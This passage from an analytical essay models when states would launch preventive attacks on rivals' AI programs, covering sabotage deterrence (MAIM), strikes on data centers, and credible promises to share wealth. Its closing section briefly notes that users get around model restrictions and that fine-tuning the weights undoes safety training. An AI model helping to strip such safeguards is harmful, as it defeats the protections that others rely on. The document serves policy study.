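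Strategists also disagree about whether a lead has to be perfect to be useful. According to Winter-Levy, most academics who study the question think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little if the remainder could still devastate the attacker. But American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If they are right, a leader with an imperfect ability to disarm its rival could make more credible threats and extract larger concessions. The weaker state's share would then fall gradually as the leader's capabilities improved, instead of collapsing at some threshold.

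Fearon's argument concerns conquest and coercion, so it doesn't determine the value of s. A secure nuclear arsenal can protect a state's territory without giving it a large share of the world's growth. If the lagging state's leaders care mainly about survival, secure deterrence removes most of their reason to attack. But if they value resources linearly and expect the leading state to claim everything outside their borders, s could be close to zero even without an invasion.

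Leaders may also act on a threat that isn't real. In another essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that a state could attack because it feared its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if the technology could not actually do this. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

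### How sure the weaker state would have to be

Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: whether AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to gain one, and whether it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary gives each a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is only one in eight.

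Whether one in eight is low enough depends on the stakes. In Patell and Guest's model, the weaker state attacks if the probability that its rival will exploit its advantage exceeds the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. If the loss from war is 1 and the loss from exploitation is 3, the threshold is one in three, so the state waits. If the future becomes ten times richer and the loss from exploitation rises to 30, the threshold falls to one in 30, and the state attacks even though it still puts the probability of exploitation at one in eight.

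If most of the cost of war is fixed, the doubts that prevent war today could therefore become insufficient as V grows. The model somewhat exaggerates this danger because it assumes that an attack always prevents exploitation.

Patell and Guest add that an adversary might expect an American advantage to be temporary. It might hope to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage. Restraint would then need to last only until the situation changed, and the adversary could expect to recover even if restraint failed.

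### How long domination would have to last

Let m be the fraction of the future's value that arrives while the rival is dominant. During that time the weaker state receives the share s, and afterwards the two sides divide everything equally. Waiting is then worth

(ms + (1 − m)/2)V

With s at 0.1, this is (0.5 − 0.4m)V. Suppose w is 0.5, a war would destroy 30 percent of the future, and the fixed cost is small enough to ignore. Attacking is then worth 0.35V, which is better only if m exceeds 0.375, meaning that the rival's dominance would have to cover more than three-eighths of all future value.

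If a rich future consists of equally valuable years, m is the length of the domination divided by the length of the future:

| Length of the rich future | Value covered by a ten-year lead (m) | Length of lead needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 7.5 years |
| 100 years | 10% | 37.5 years |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 375 years |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 375,000 years |

In a 1,000-year future, the weaker state loses four years' worth of the world's total value from ten years of domination, because it receives a tenth instead of half. It loses 150 years' worth from the war. More generally, with w at 0.5 and s at 0.1, attacking is worthwhile only if d is below 0.8m. If the domination is permanent, the limit is the familiar 80 percent. If it covers 1 percent of the future, the limit is 0.8 percent, so even a war that destroyed 1 percent would be too destructive.

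V can grow because each year becomes more valuable or because the future contains more years. If a lead is temporary, making every year ten times more valuable leaves m unchanged, but making the future ten times longer cuts m to a tenth, while the war still destroys the same fraction of the total. A richer future therefore strengthens the motive to attack only if dominance lasts about as long as the value does. Many of the largest estimates of V assume very long futures, in which a ten-year lead matters least.

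A leader who looks only 20 years ahead, however, would attack to prevent ten years of domination, because those years make up half of the future the leader cares about. A leader who looks more than about 27 years ahead would not attack. If the leader instead discounts the future at a constant rate, attacking is worthwhile only when that rate is above about 4.7 percent a year.

The equal split afterwards is a generous assumption. A leader could use ten years of dominance to claim resources in space or write the rules of later institutions. If the weaker state's share never recovered above 30 percent, attacking for an expected 35 percent would be better however short the domination was. To estimate m, a state therefore has to judge how much of the future the lead would decide, which may be far more than the years when the rival is militarily ahead.

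A leader who is unsure whether domination would last can use the average value of m. If domination has a 30 percent chance of being permanent and would otherwise be very brief, m is about 0.3, and waiting is better. Attacking is better only if the chance of permanence exceeds 37.5 percent.

### When power shifts slowly

A slow shift in power gives the two sides more time to bargain. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) shows that such a shift can still cause war if it lasts long enough, because the rising state can compensate its rival only until the shift is complete. If too much of the total value comes after that point, even handing over everything before then may not be enough.

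Powell's model shows how this works. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning a war today and pₖ its chance k periods from now. Giving the declining state all the benefits until then keeps the peace only if that state cannot expect more from fighting now. It attacks if, for any k,

δᵏpₖ − p > d/(1 − d)

In the earlier example of a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 over four periods, the right side is 0.25. With δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.09 after four periods, so the declining state does not attack. With δ at 0.99, the left side is 0.36 and it attacks, even though no single period's change would cause a war.

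Late gains can have the same effect. When δ is 0.9 but AI's wealth arrives only once the four-period shift is complete, the declining state attacks if each later period is worth more than about 2.6 times a present one. A gradual rise in AI capabilities is therefore safest if the economic gains are also gradual.

### Waiting for better information

A leader who is unsure whether a rival's lead would be permanent can also wait and find out. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the lead will be permanent and a 40 percent chance that it will quickly disappear. With the same shares as before, attacking now is worth 35 percent of the future and never attacking is worth 26 percent, so the state should attack if those are the only options.

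Now suppose that waiting one more year would reveal the truth but lower the attacker's expected share of what survives, w, from 0.5 to 0.4. If the danger is real, attacking then is worth 28 percent of the future. If it was a false alarm, the state keeps its half without a war. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 50, or 36.8 percent, which is better than attacking now. Attacking now would be better if the delay lowered w below about 0.36.

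The case for waiting is stronger when war would be more destructive. If war would destroy 60 percent of the future, attacking at once is worth 20 percent. A state certain that it would otherwise be permanently dominated would still attack, since it would get only 10 percent if it didn't. But a state that is only 60 percent sure should wait, even if it will never have another chance to attack, because never attacking is worth 26 percent. It would have to be more than 75 percent sure for attacking to be the better choice.

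These benefits depend on learning something useful during the delay. In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, but a breakthrough in AI might leave no comparable trace. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the greatest danger, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. A state deciding whether to attack benefits more clearly from transparency than from speed. If it learns that its rival is far from a decisive lead, it no longer has a reason to attack, whereas faster progress leaves it less time to discover that an alarm was false.

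## Estimating what a preventive attack would achieve

An attack on a rival's AI program might stop it for good, delay it, or start a general war. The attacker's expected share, w, averages over these outcomes, so a government estimating w has to judge how likely each one is and what share it would be left with.

Suppose a state expects 10 percent of the future if its rival becomes dominant:

| Result of attacking | Attacker's share of the original future | Change compared with waiting |
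|---|---|---|
| The rival's program stops and the two sides divide the future equally | 50% | +40 points |
| The rival becomes dominant anyway, slightly later | about 10% | about 0 |
| A general war destroys the rich future | 0% | −10 points |

Stopping the rival gains four times as much as a general war loses. So if the fixed cost is negligible, a state that values resources linearly should attack whenever the chance of stopping the rival is more than a quarter of the chance of starting a general war. With a 10 percent chance of stopping the rival, a 30 percent chance of general war and a 60 percent chance of only delaying the rival, attacking has an expected value of 11 percent of the future. A government that followed this rule would accept a 30 percent risk of destroying the rich future for everyone in exchange for a 10 percent chance of stopping the rival.

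If the state instead expects to get 30 percent of the future under domination, it gains 20 percentage points by stopping the rival and loses 30 in a general war. Success would have to be one and a half times as likely as general war. A state's expectations about peace can thus matter more than the quality of its plan of attack.

Multiplying the average w by the average 1 − d can give the wrong answer, because attacks tend to destroy most when they go badly. Suppose an attack has an even chance of destroying nothing and securing half of the future, and otherwise starts a war that destroys 90 percent and leaves the attacker a tenth of the rest. The average w is 0.3 and the average 1 − d is 0.55, which multiply to an expected share of 16.5 percent. The correct figure is 25.5 percent, the average of the attacker's 50 percent share in the first outcome and 1 percent share in the second.

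### An attack that only buys time

Delaying a rival's AI also delays the medicines, machines and income that the attacker would have received from it. Suppose the rich future would last 100 years and end on a fixed date, and an attack postpones its start by five years. If the rival still becomes dominant, a state with an s of 0.1 receives 9.5 percent of the original future instead of 10 percent. The world loses 5 percent, but nine-tenths of that loss falls on others. A state that expects little from peace therefore has little reason to care about the gains it postpones.

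The delay is useful to the attacker only if it changes who ends up dominant. The attacker might catch up, for example, or negotiate an equal division. The table gives the lowest chance of this at which attacking pays, if the attack has no other costs:

| Share if dominated (s) | Six-month delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 17% |
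| 0.4 | 2% | 21% | 44% |

These percentages don't depend on V, because the delay removes the same fraction of the future's value whatever V is. But they vary with how far ahead leaders look. For a leader who counts only the next 20 years, a five-year delay removes a quarter of that value, and if s is 0.3, the chance of catching up would have to be at least 50 percent.

A short delay does little harm, but it may not be long enough for China to catch up. If American progress stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, China would still be about one month behind, down from an average of seven. The remaining gap would probably be larger, because followers learn partly by copying the leader and would have less to copy. The United States could also retaliate against Chinese data centers, which would slow China's program too and might leave the gap as wide as before.

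### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, covertly at first and with physical attacks if necessary. Since every state can foresee this, none makes the bid. They think this already describes the relationship between the AI powers, and they want governments to make it more stable. They combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to remain competitive.

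The proposal works only if rivals can notice a dangerous project in time and sabotage it, since a state that could protect its project would have no reason to fear sabotage. The threat of sabotage also has to be believable, even though carrying it out could start a war.

The more the leading state would lose from sabotage, the less vulnerable its project has to be for the threat to deter it. Suppose it would get 50 percent of the future by holding back and 90 percent if its project succeeded. If sabotage would leave it with 40 percent, a leader whose utility is linear in its share would hold back only if sabotage had more than an 80 percent chance of working. If sabotage would leave it with 10 percent, a chance above 50 percent would be enough. Mild sabotage therefore has to be very reliable to deter the leader, while harsher sabotage can deter it with a lower chance of success but is more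 likely to start a war.

Delaney, who also wrote the IAPS review, estimates the chance that such a system will emerge, with the United States in the lead and China making the threats. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months and, if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that such a system will emerge.

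The same estimates imply a roughly 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. If an attack that failed to make the United States back down always led to a general war that left China with nothing, attacking would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent of the future, so China should attack only if it expected less than that under American dominance. But the United States might instead continue its work at better-protected sites, and China would have gained only a delay. All three probabilities are one researcher's judgments, and Delaney acknowledges that they affect one another. For instance, China may be less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response.

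The leader might back down for its own sake if slowing AI development would make it easier to keep AI under human control. Delaney values each possible future by multiplying the chance of control by the value of what follows. Suppose the United States would have a 50 percent chance of keeping control if it raced, and would then receive 90 percent of the future. Racing would be worth 45 percent of the future to it. A joint slowdown that raised the chance of control to 90 percent but left the United States with half of the future would be worth the same. That slowdown would raise China's expected share from 5 percent to 45 percent. If the United States had more than about a 56 percent chance of keeping control while racing, it would do better to race than to accept half of the future, even if a slowdown guaranteed control. Delaney expects that China would have to limit its own AI too, because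 sabotaging the American program while racing ahead would invite escalation.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper from RAND, Root (2026) models several versions of the race to AGI. The last version adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AI to other actors. Root concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on limiting that spread.

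### Objections to the sabotage proposal

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, dispute most of what the proposal requires. As Mazarr summarizes their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. If a state reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it might also be able to block their attack, which gives states a reason to hurry. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

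Delaney's review sets out possible answers, drawing on several critiques and a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds of targets, because a limited number of sites hold most of the computing power. Protecting those sites would take time and money, which could help China catch up. If China had tampered with American AI systems, or even claimed that it had, the US military might not trust them enough to use them.

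Unclear thresholds can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never fire. China could begin with small attacks to show how seriously it took the danger while leaving time to negotiate. This argument is stronger if AI improves gradually, because a state whose rival might become invulnerable within weeks doesn't have months to demonstrate its resolve.

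China might also fail to foresee the danger. Delaney notes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even if Chinese spies reported accurately on an American project, their government could misjudge what it would lead to.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new products. On this view, no single advance would let one state dominate, so a preventive attack would achieve little. So he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and make its society and infrastructure more resilient. But he accepts that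 leaders who wrongly expected a sudden shift might still attack.

Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree about whether vulnerable data centers are good for peace. Mazarr argues that the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, so he wants states to hide, disperse and protect their AI systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however fast AI progresses. But a state that could survive sabotage would also be freer to seek dominance, which the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent.

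In the opening example, resilience could make waiting better than attacking. If better protection cut the chance of stopping the rival from 10 percent to 5 percent and raised the chance of merely delaying it from 60 percent to 65 percent, attacking would be worth 9 percent of the future instead of 11 percent. The state would do better to wait for its expected 10 percent. But if the rival also became more determined to dominate once it felt safe, and the state's expected share from waiting fell to 5 percent, attacking would be worth 5.75 percent and the state would do better to attack.

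### Build-ups that a rival can see

In the river story, Upland's fleet was coming whatever Upland decided. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine a state that can choose whether to arm. If its rival can see the choice, the threat of preventive war deters any build-up large enough to provoke one. A preventive war against a deliberate build-up therefore requires some uncertainty about whether the build-up is happening.

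Suppose Upland and Lowland have agreed to split each year's tolls, giving Upland $5.5 million over ten years and Lowland $4.5 million. If Upland openly builds a fleet, Lowland attacks and Upland can expect only $4 million. Upland does better by not building, so it doesn't build and Lowland doesn't attack.

If Upland could hide the work, it would collect its usual $0.55 million this year and then all of the remaining $9 million. Building in secret would pay off on average if Lowland's chance of discovering the fleet in time were below about 73 percent. Lowland knows this, so an empty-looking shipyard no longer reassures it. Waiting is worth $4.5 million to Lowland if there is no fleet but only $0.45 million if there is one, while war is worth $4 million. Lowland should therefore attack if it thinks the chance that a fleet is under construction is above about 12 percent, which means it may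 attack even when Upland isn't building one.

Cheaper attacks make such mistakes more likely. If the war cost Lowland $600,000 instead of $1 million, a suspicion of 2.5 percent would be enough for it to attack. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The more visible AI projects are, the more this supports Hendrycks and colleagues over their critics. Delaney thinks that spies inside a rival's leading AI project would provide decent knowledge of its capabilities and plans, and that greater uncertainty seems to raise the risk of war. But spies who find no secret project might have missed one.

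Visibility is also less helpful if the rising state cannot stop. Governments order naval fleets, but companies develop AI for profit, and a country that gave it up would lose its benefits to hospitals, factories and employment as well as its military uses. The larger V is, the more a state would give up by stopping. If it would rather risk sabotage than forgo AI, its rivals still face the original commitment problem even if they can watch the entire build-up.

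### Which side is more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify four variables that affect the danger of preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes them from RAND's version of the paper. All four have counterparts in the basic test:

| Variable | An attack is more tempting if leaders expect | Main terms affected |
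|---|---|---|
| The coming shift in power | a large, fast and lasting shift | s, and the share of the future it covers |
| Effectiveness of prevention | force to stop their state's decline | w |
| Cost of prevention | limited retaliation and damage | c and d |
| Inevitability of conflict | a later war, or extreme demands from a stronger rival | s |

The variables have to be considered together. A large shift in power is less alarming if the rival seems friendly, and even when the rival is hostile, there is little reason to attack if the attack would fail. Burdette and Demelash find the danger of preventive attack greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders would also have to believe that they could use force without starting a general war that left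 them just as badly off.

Clark infers that the danger depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. This puts their advisers in a dilemma, because convincing a government that AI will transform the world may also convince it that a rival's AI is worth attacking. Clark notes that the danger would be smaller if AI spread slowly through the economy and armed forces, because states would expect to have time to catch up. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to expect smaller advantages from being first. Enemies in war adapt to each other, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve against a great power.

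Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. These events have no close precedent, so the comparison is more useful than a precise probability would be.

The finding may seem odd, because a state without AGI has more to fear. Suppose a monopoly on AGI brings 90 percent of the future and parity brings half. A state facing a rival's monopoly could gain 40 percentage points by restoring parity, and a monopolist could avoid losing 40 points by keeping its rival from catching up. Under logarithmic utility, those 40 points are worth nearly three times as much to the state without AGI as to the monopolist, so the state without AGI has the stronger motive to attack.

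The monopolist may have more to gain from attacking than the laggard does. Suppose a war would destroy 10 percent of the future, and the monopolist's AI would let it keep 90 percent of the rest. Attacking would then be worth 81 percent of the future to the monopolist, compared with 50 percent for letting the rival catch up. If the laggard expected to get half of what survived a war that destroyed 60 percent of the future, attacking would be worth 20 percent to it, compared with 10 percent for waiting. Under the linear test, both should attack, but the monopolist would gain about three times as much.

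Drexler's abundance argument works best against the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, in which a monopolist strikes to keep its rival from catching up. If the monopolist let the rival catch up, it would still have half of an immensely rich future. In the earlier example of a grab for 90 percent, with V at 1,000 and logarithmic utility, such a state should not accept more than about an 8 percent risk of losing its share of the growth. It would lose this reason for restraint if it thought the rival would catch up and then dominate it.

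A monopoly is also worth less if its holder has to fight to keep it. Suppose there is an even chance that keeping it will require a war that destroys 60 percent of the future. The monopolist can then expect 63 percent of the future instead of 90, only slightly more than the 50 percent it would have under parity. A government deciding whether to race for a monopoly should use the lower figure. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the related argument that the decisive advantage that makes the race attractive also makes it likely to cause a war between great powers.

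The laggard should lower its estimate of s for the same reason. If it has an even chance of later catching up and receiving half of the future, and would otherwise receive a tenth, its s is 0.3. If the monopolist would use preventive war to stop half of its attempts to catch up, s falls to 0.2. With w at 0.5, expecting that later war raises the most destruction the laggard should accept in an attack today from 40 percent to 60 percent.

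### The debate over striking Chinese data centers

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, discusses how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices each country faces before either has it, when one is close, when only one has it and when both do. The study recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene against China's program. It also recommends talking with China about AGI and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

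Stokes wants the government to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, among other options. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French-language article about the study, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He is less worried about cyberattacks on AGI, which he says "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). A state that agreed would use a lower d for cyberattacks than for strikes, but perhaps also a lower w, because a program can recover from many kinds of sabotage.

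William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that strikes could start a war between nuclear powers. He called attacking data centers over what they might do in future "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news portal China.com used a similar phrase in the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which means "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centers". The article's summary says the study reeks of gunpowder. A portal's headline is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but it shows how one country's contingency planning can look like a threat to the other. If Chinese leaders took the proposal as evidence that the United States would attack their AI program anyway, they would expect less from peace and have more reason to hide the program.

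In March 2026, during an ongoing war, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a government would bomb data centers in China or the United States.

Stokes's analysis of AGI also gives the United States a reason to wait. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If the United States attacked as soon as China reached AGI, it could therefore start a war over an advantage that China would never have gained. Waiting would let the United States see whether China was succeeding, but by then China might be more capable and harder to stop. Stokes also warns that nobody may be able to tell exactly when a country reaches AGI, so he wants American agencies to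 work out in advance what intelligence would justify an attack.

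## Testing whether a promise to share would be believed

A leading state might prevent an attack by promising to share the future with its rival. Suppose it would otherwise leave the rival 10 percent of the future, and it promises 30 percent. A war would destroy half of the future, and the rival expects to get half of what survives, so attacking is worth 25 percent to it. If the fixed cost of war is negligible, the rival does better to wait only if it thinks the leader is more than 75 percent likely to keep its word, since at 75 percent waiting is also worth 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25 percent.

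Drexler's abundance argument requires that a weaker state get a tolerable share. Copying and low prices may give it part of that share even without a promise. The 10 percent here includes whatever the state gets this way, and the rest depends on the leader keeping the promise.

### Signals of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They call this policy "restraint", and it is meant to protect the United States from a preventive war. A promise to share wealth goes further than a promise to let a rival survive, but a state that makes either promise may later gain by breaking it.

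A state can try to make a promise believable with a costly signal, which either reveals its intentions or changes its later incentives. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, using a classification by Quek:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilizing troops |
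| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | A deposit with a third party |

Sunk and installment costs are poor signals that a promise to share is sincere. A government that secretly plans to dominate its rival has even more reason to avoid a war now than one with no such plan, so it would pay at least as much to look harmless. Once it had the advantage, it would owe the same amount whether or not it kept its promise.

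Tying hands works only if breaking the promise would hurt enough. American voters might not punish a president who made the country richer by breaking a promise to an adversary. Other governments usually punish a state that breaks a promise in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. The signal has to restrain a state that may become far stronger than it is today, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

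They also describe a type shift problem: a government may sincerely intend to share, but its successor may not, or its own aims may change once domination becomes possible. Suppose the promise has to survive three changes of government, and each new government has a 10 percent chance of abandoning it. The promise then has about a 73 percent chance of surviving all three, slightly less than the rival in the opening example needs.

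Laws can make a promise harder for a later government to abandon. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the decision to strike first, but such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within a day.

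### How large the penalty has to be

Patell and Guest analyze tying hands with a formal model. State A may be restrained or aggressive, and State B doesn't know which. A first accepts a penalty that applies only if it later exploits a decisive advantage. B then decides whether to start a war that would harm both states. If B waits, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

In this model, both types of government can accept the penalty, avoid war and leave the advantage unused if and only if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance. B does not need to know A's intentions, because the penalty would deter even an aggressive government from using the advantage.

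B can't learn those intentions from whether a government accepts a smaller penalty either. If only restrained governments accepted it, B would trust any government that did, so an aggressive one would accept it too and avoid the war. The exception is an aggressive government that would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will develop powerful AI of its own. That government would refuse a penalty that exceeds the gain from dominance by at least the cost of war, and B could infer from the refusal that it was aggressive.

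### A bond that becomes too small

The gain from dominance may grow with V while the penalty stays the same. Suppose the leader in the opening example deposits a bond of 1, which it loses if it breaks its promise. This is an enormous bond, because 1 stands for everything the present is worth. Leaving the rival 10 percent instead of the promised 30 percent gains the leader 0.2V. If a war has a fixed cost of 1 for the rival, the results are:

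| V | Leader's gain from cheating | Gain after losing the bond | Rival's value from attacking | Rival's value from waiting if the leader cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.63 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 199 | 249 | 100 |

Once V exceeds 5, the leader gains more by cheating than it loses by giving up the bond, so the bond no longer guarantees the promise. When V is 1.5, the guarantee holds, but the rival would wait even without it. When V is 10, the rival needs a guarantee in order to wait, and the bond doesn't provide one. When V is 1,000, the leader would gain 200 times the value of the bond by cheating.

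The leader can keep the bond effective at higher values of V by promising less. With V at 10, a promise of 17 percent is worth 1.7 to the rival, which is better than attacking. Breaking that promise gains the leader only 0.7, so the bond is large enough to deter it. Once V exceeds about 13, any promise generous enough to prevent an attack is also worth breaking.

The penalty has to be at least 0.2V to guarantee the original promise at every V. Diminishing returns do not change this, because any leader who prefers more wealth to less would give up 1 to gain 200, but they do make shame more effective. Under logarithmic utility, increasing the leader's share from 70 to 90 percent adds 0.25 units of satisfaction at any V, so shame that outweighs the gain in a poor world also outweighs it in a rich one. Under linear utility, the gain exceeds any fixed amount of shame once V is large enough.

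Patell and Guest see the same difficulty with deposits, and suggest increasing them as the economy grows or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. But a dominant state could also break a promise to increase the deposit, and few governments would give up a fifth of vast future wealth to keep their artifacts.

Computer chips may be a better deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Their value would probably rise with the value of AI, so the penalty would grow with V. The United States could try to recapture the chips, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. If the host had only an even chance of acting quickly enough, the chips would have to be worth 0.4V to guarantee the promise.

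### Exploitation without an invasion

A dominant state can take much of a weaker state's wealth without invading it. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) model a dominant state that influences a weaker one's access to resources and markets. After the weaker state invests, the dominant state takes as much of the proceeds as it can without provoking a war. The weaker state foresees this and invests too little.

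Suppose an investment of I produces 20√I. A state that could keep everything it produced would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. A state with a 20 percent chance of winning a war can secure only a fifth of what it produces, so it invests 4 and produces 40. The two states' combined net gain is then only 36. Peace therefore wastes 64 per period that the winner of a war could collect. In the model, war breaks out if this waste, after discounting, exceeds what both sides would spend on fighting.

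Even a state that is growing stronger may attack under these conditions, although in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state prefers to wait. If AI made every investment ten times as productive, states would invest more and peace would waste 6,400. If the cost of war stayed the same, the motive to attack would grow. Domination could also reduce V, since a state that expected to lose its robots and power plants would build fewer of them. A dominant state that could bind itself to fair terms might therefore gain from doing so.

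Monteiro and Debs apply the theory to 1941. Germany's economy was 43 percent the size of the American economy in 1938, and Japan's was 23 percent in 1940. Both had been catching up since 1929, but they depended on resources that the United States controlled. In April 1939, Franklin Roosevelt asked Hitler to renounce attacks on more than thirty countries and offered to consider freer trade in return. Monteiro and Debs point out that the United States could not irreversibly commit to generous terms if Germany stayed weaker. In July 1941, the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

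The Japanese case is weak evidence that a dominant state would exploit a peaceful one, because the United States was responding to Japan's conquests. Japan had been fighting a major war in China since 1937 and had just begun its advance into Southeast Asia. Monteiro and Debs claim only that economic motives were one important cause among several. The case is better evidence that a government may choose a war it will probably lose rather than remain dependent.

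Trade institutions can help by making a dominant state lose more if it singles out a weaker one. In 2018, Monteiro and Debs expected China's membership of the World Trade Organization to help keep the peace with the United States. Later American limits on selling advanced chips to China suggest that membership does little to protect access to the resources that matter most to AI.

### Sharing ownership before anyone leads

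A rival needs a promise less if it already owns part of the leader's AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting foreign governments and citizens buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, perhaps capped at a level such as 20 percent for each country. A country that owned a fifth of a company would be entitled to a fifth of its profits, however large they became. If one company kept half of the future's value and China owned a fifth of that company, China's s would rise by 10 percentage points.

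China would need evidence that the United States would respect its shares even when they were worth a tenth of the future. The United States would gain 0.1V by seizing them, so the temptation would also grow with V. Bostrom hopes that political and business leaders who own shares would oppose a seizure. The company could also keep data centers and copies of its models abroad, where the United States could not easily take them.

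Several countries could also hold keys to the data centers in the United States. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed regular approval from at least four, any six countries could shut them down by refusing. The penalty for seizing foreigners' shares would then grow with the value of the data centers. But China would need five partners to force a shutdown, and the United States might secretly build data centers without the locks.

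The main objection to shared ownership is that a shareholder can be rich and still defenseless. Bostrom expects the host government to consider restricting sales of the most capable AI, so he thinks rivals might continue their own projects even if they trusted that government to respect their shares. He also notes that many people and states care about their relative position, which dividends may not improve.

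Joint control could make a project's members more secure. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project that draws on Intelsat, an international organization that built a global satellite network. Member countries would invest in the project, receive returns and ban frontier AI training outside it. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

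Most of these countries are American allies and so are unlikely to attack the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* acknowledges that such a project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. Excluding China could even lower China's s. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, countries could demand access to a leader's model by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. These threats would be less likely to work against a group that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

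### AI that refuses to help

A state could also try to make cheating impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which define how an AI model should behave, and train their models to refuse to help subjugate other states. The guarantee would not have to grow with V, because it would block the gain from cheating.

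The rival would have to be confident that the models refuse reliably, that nobody has retrained them, that they won't help build successors without the restriction, and that the United States has no secret models. If each of these independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four would be 66 percent. Users can often get around the restrictions on today's models, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training.

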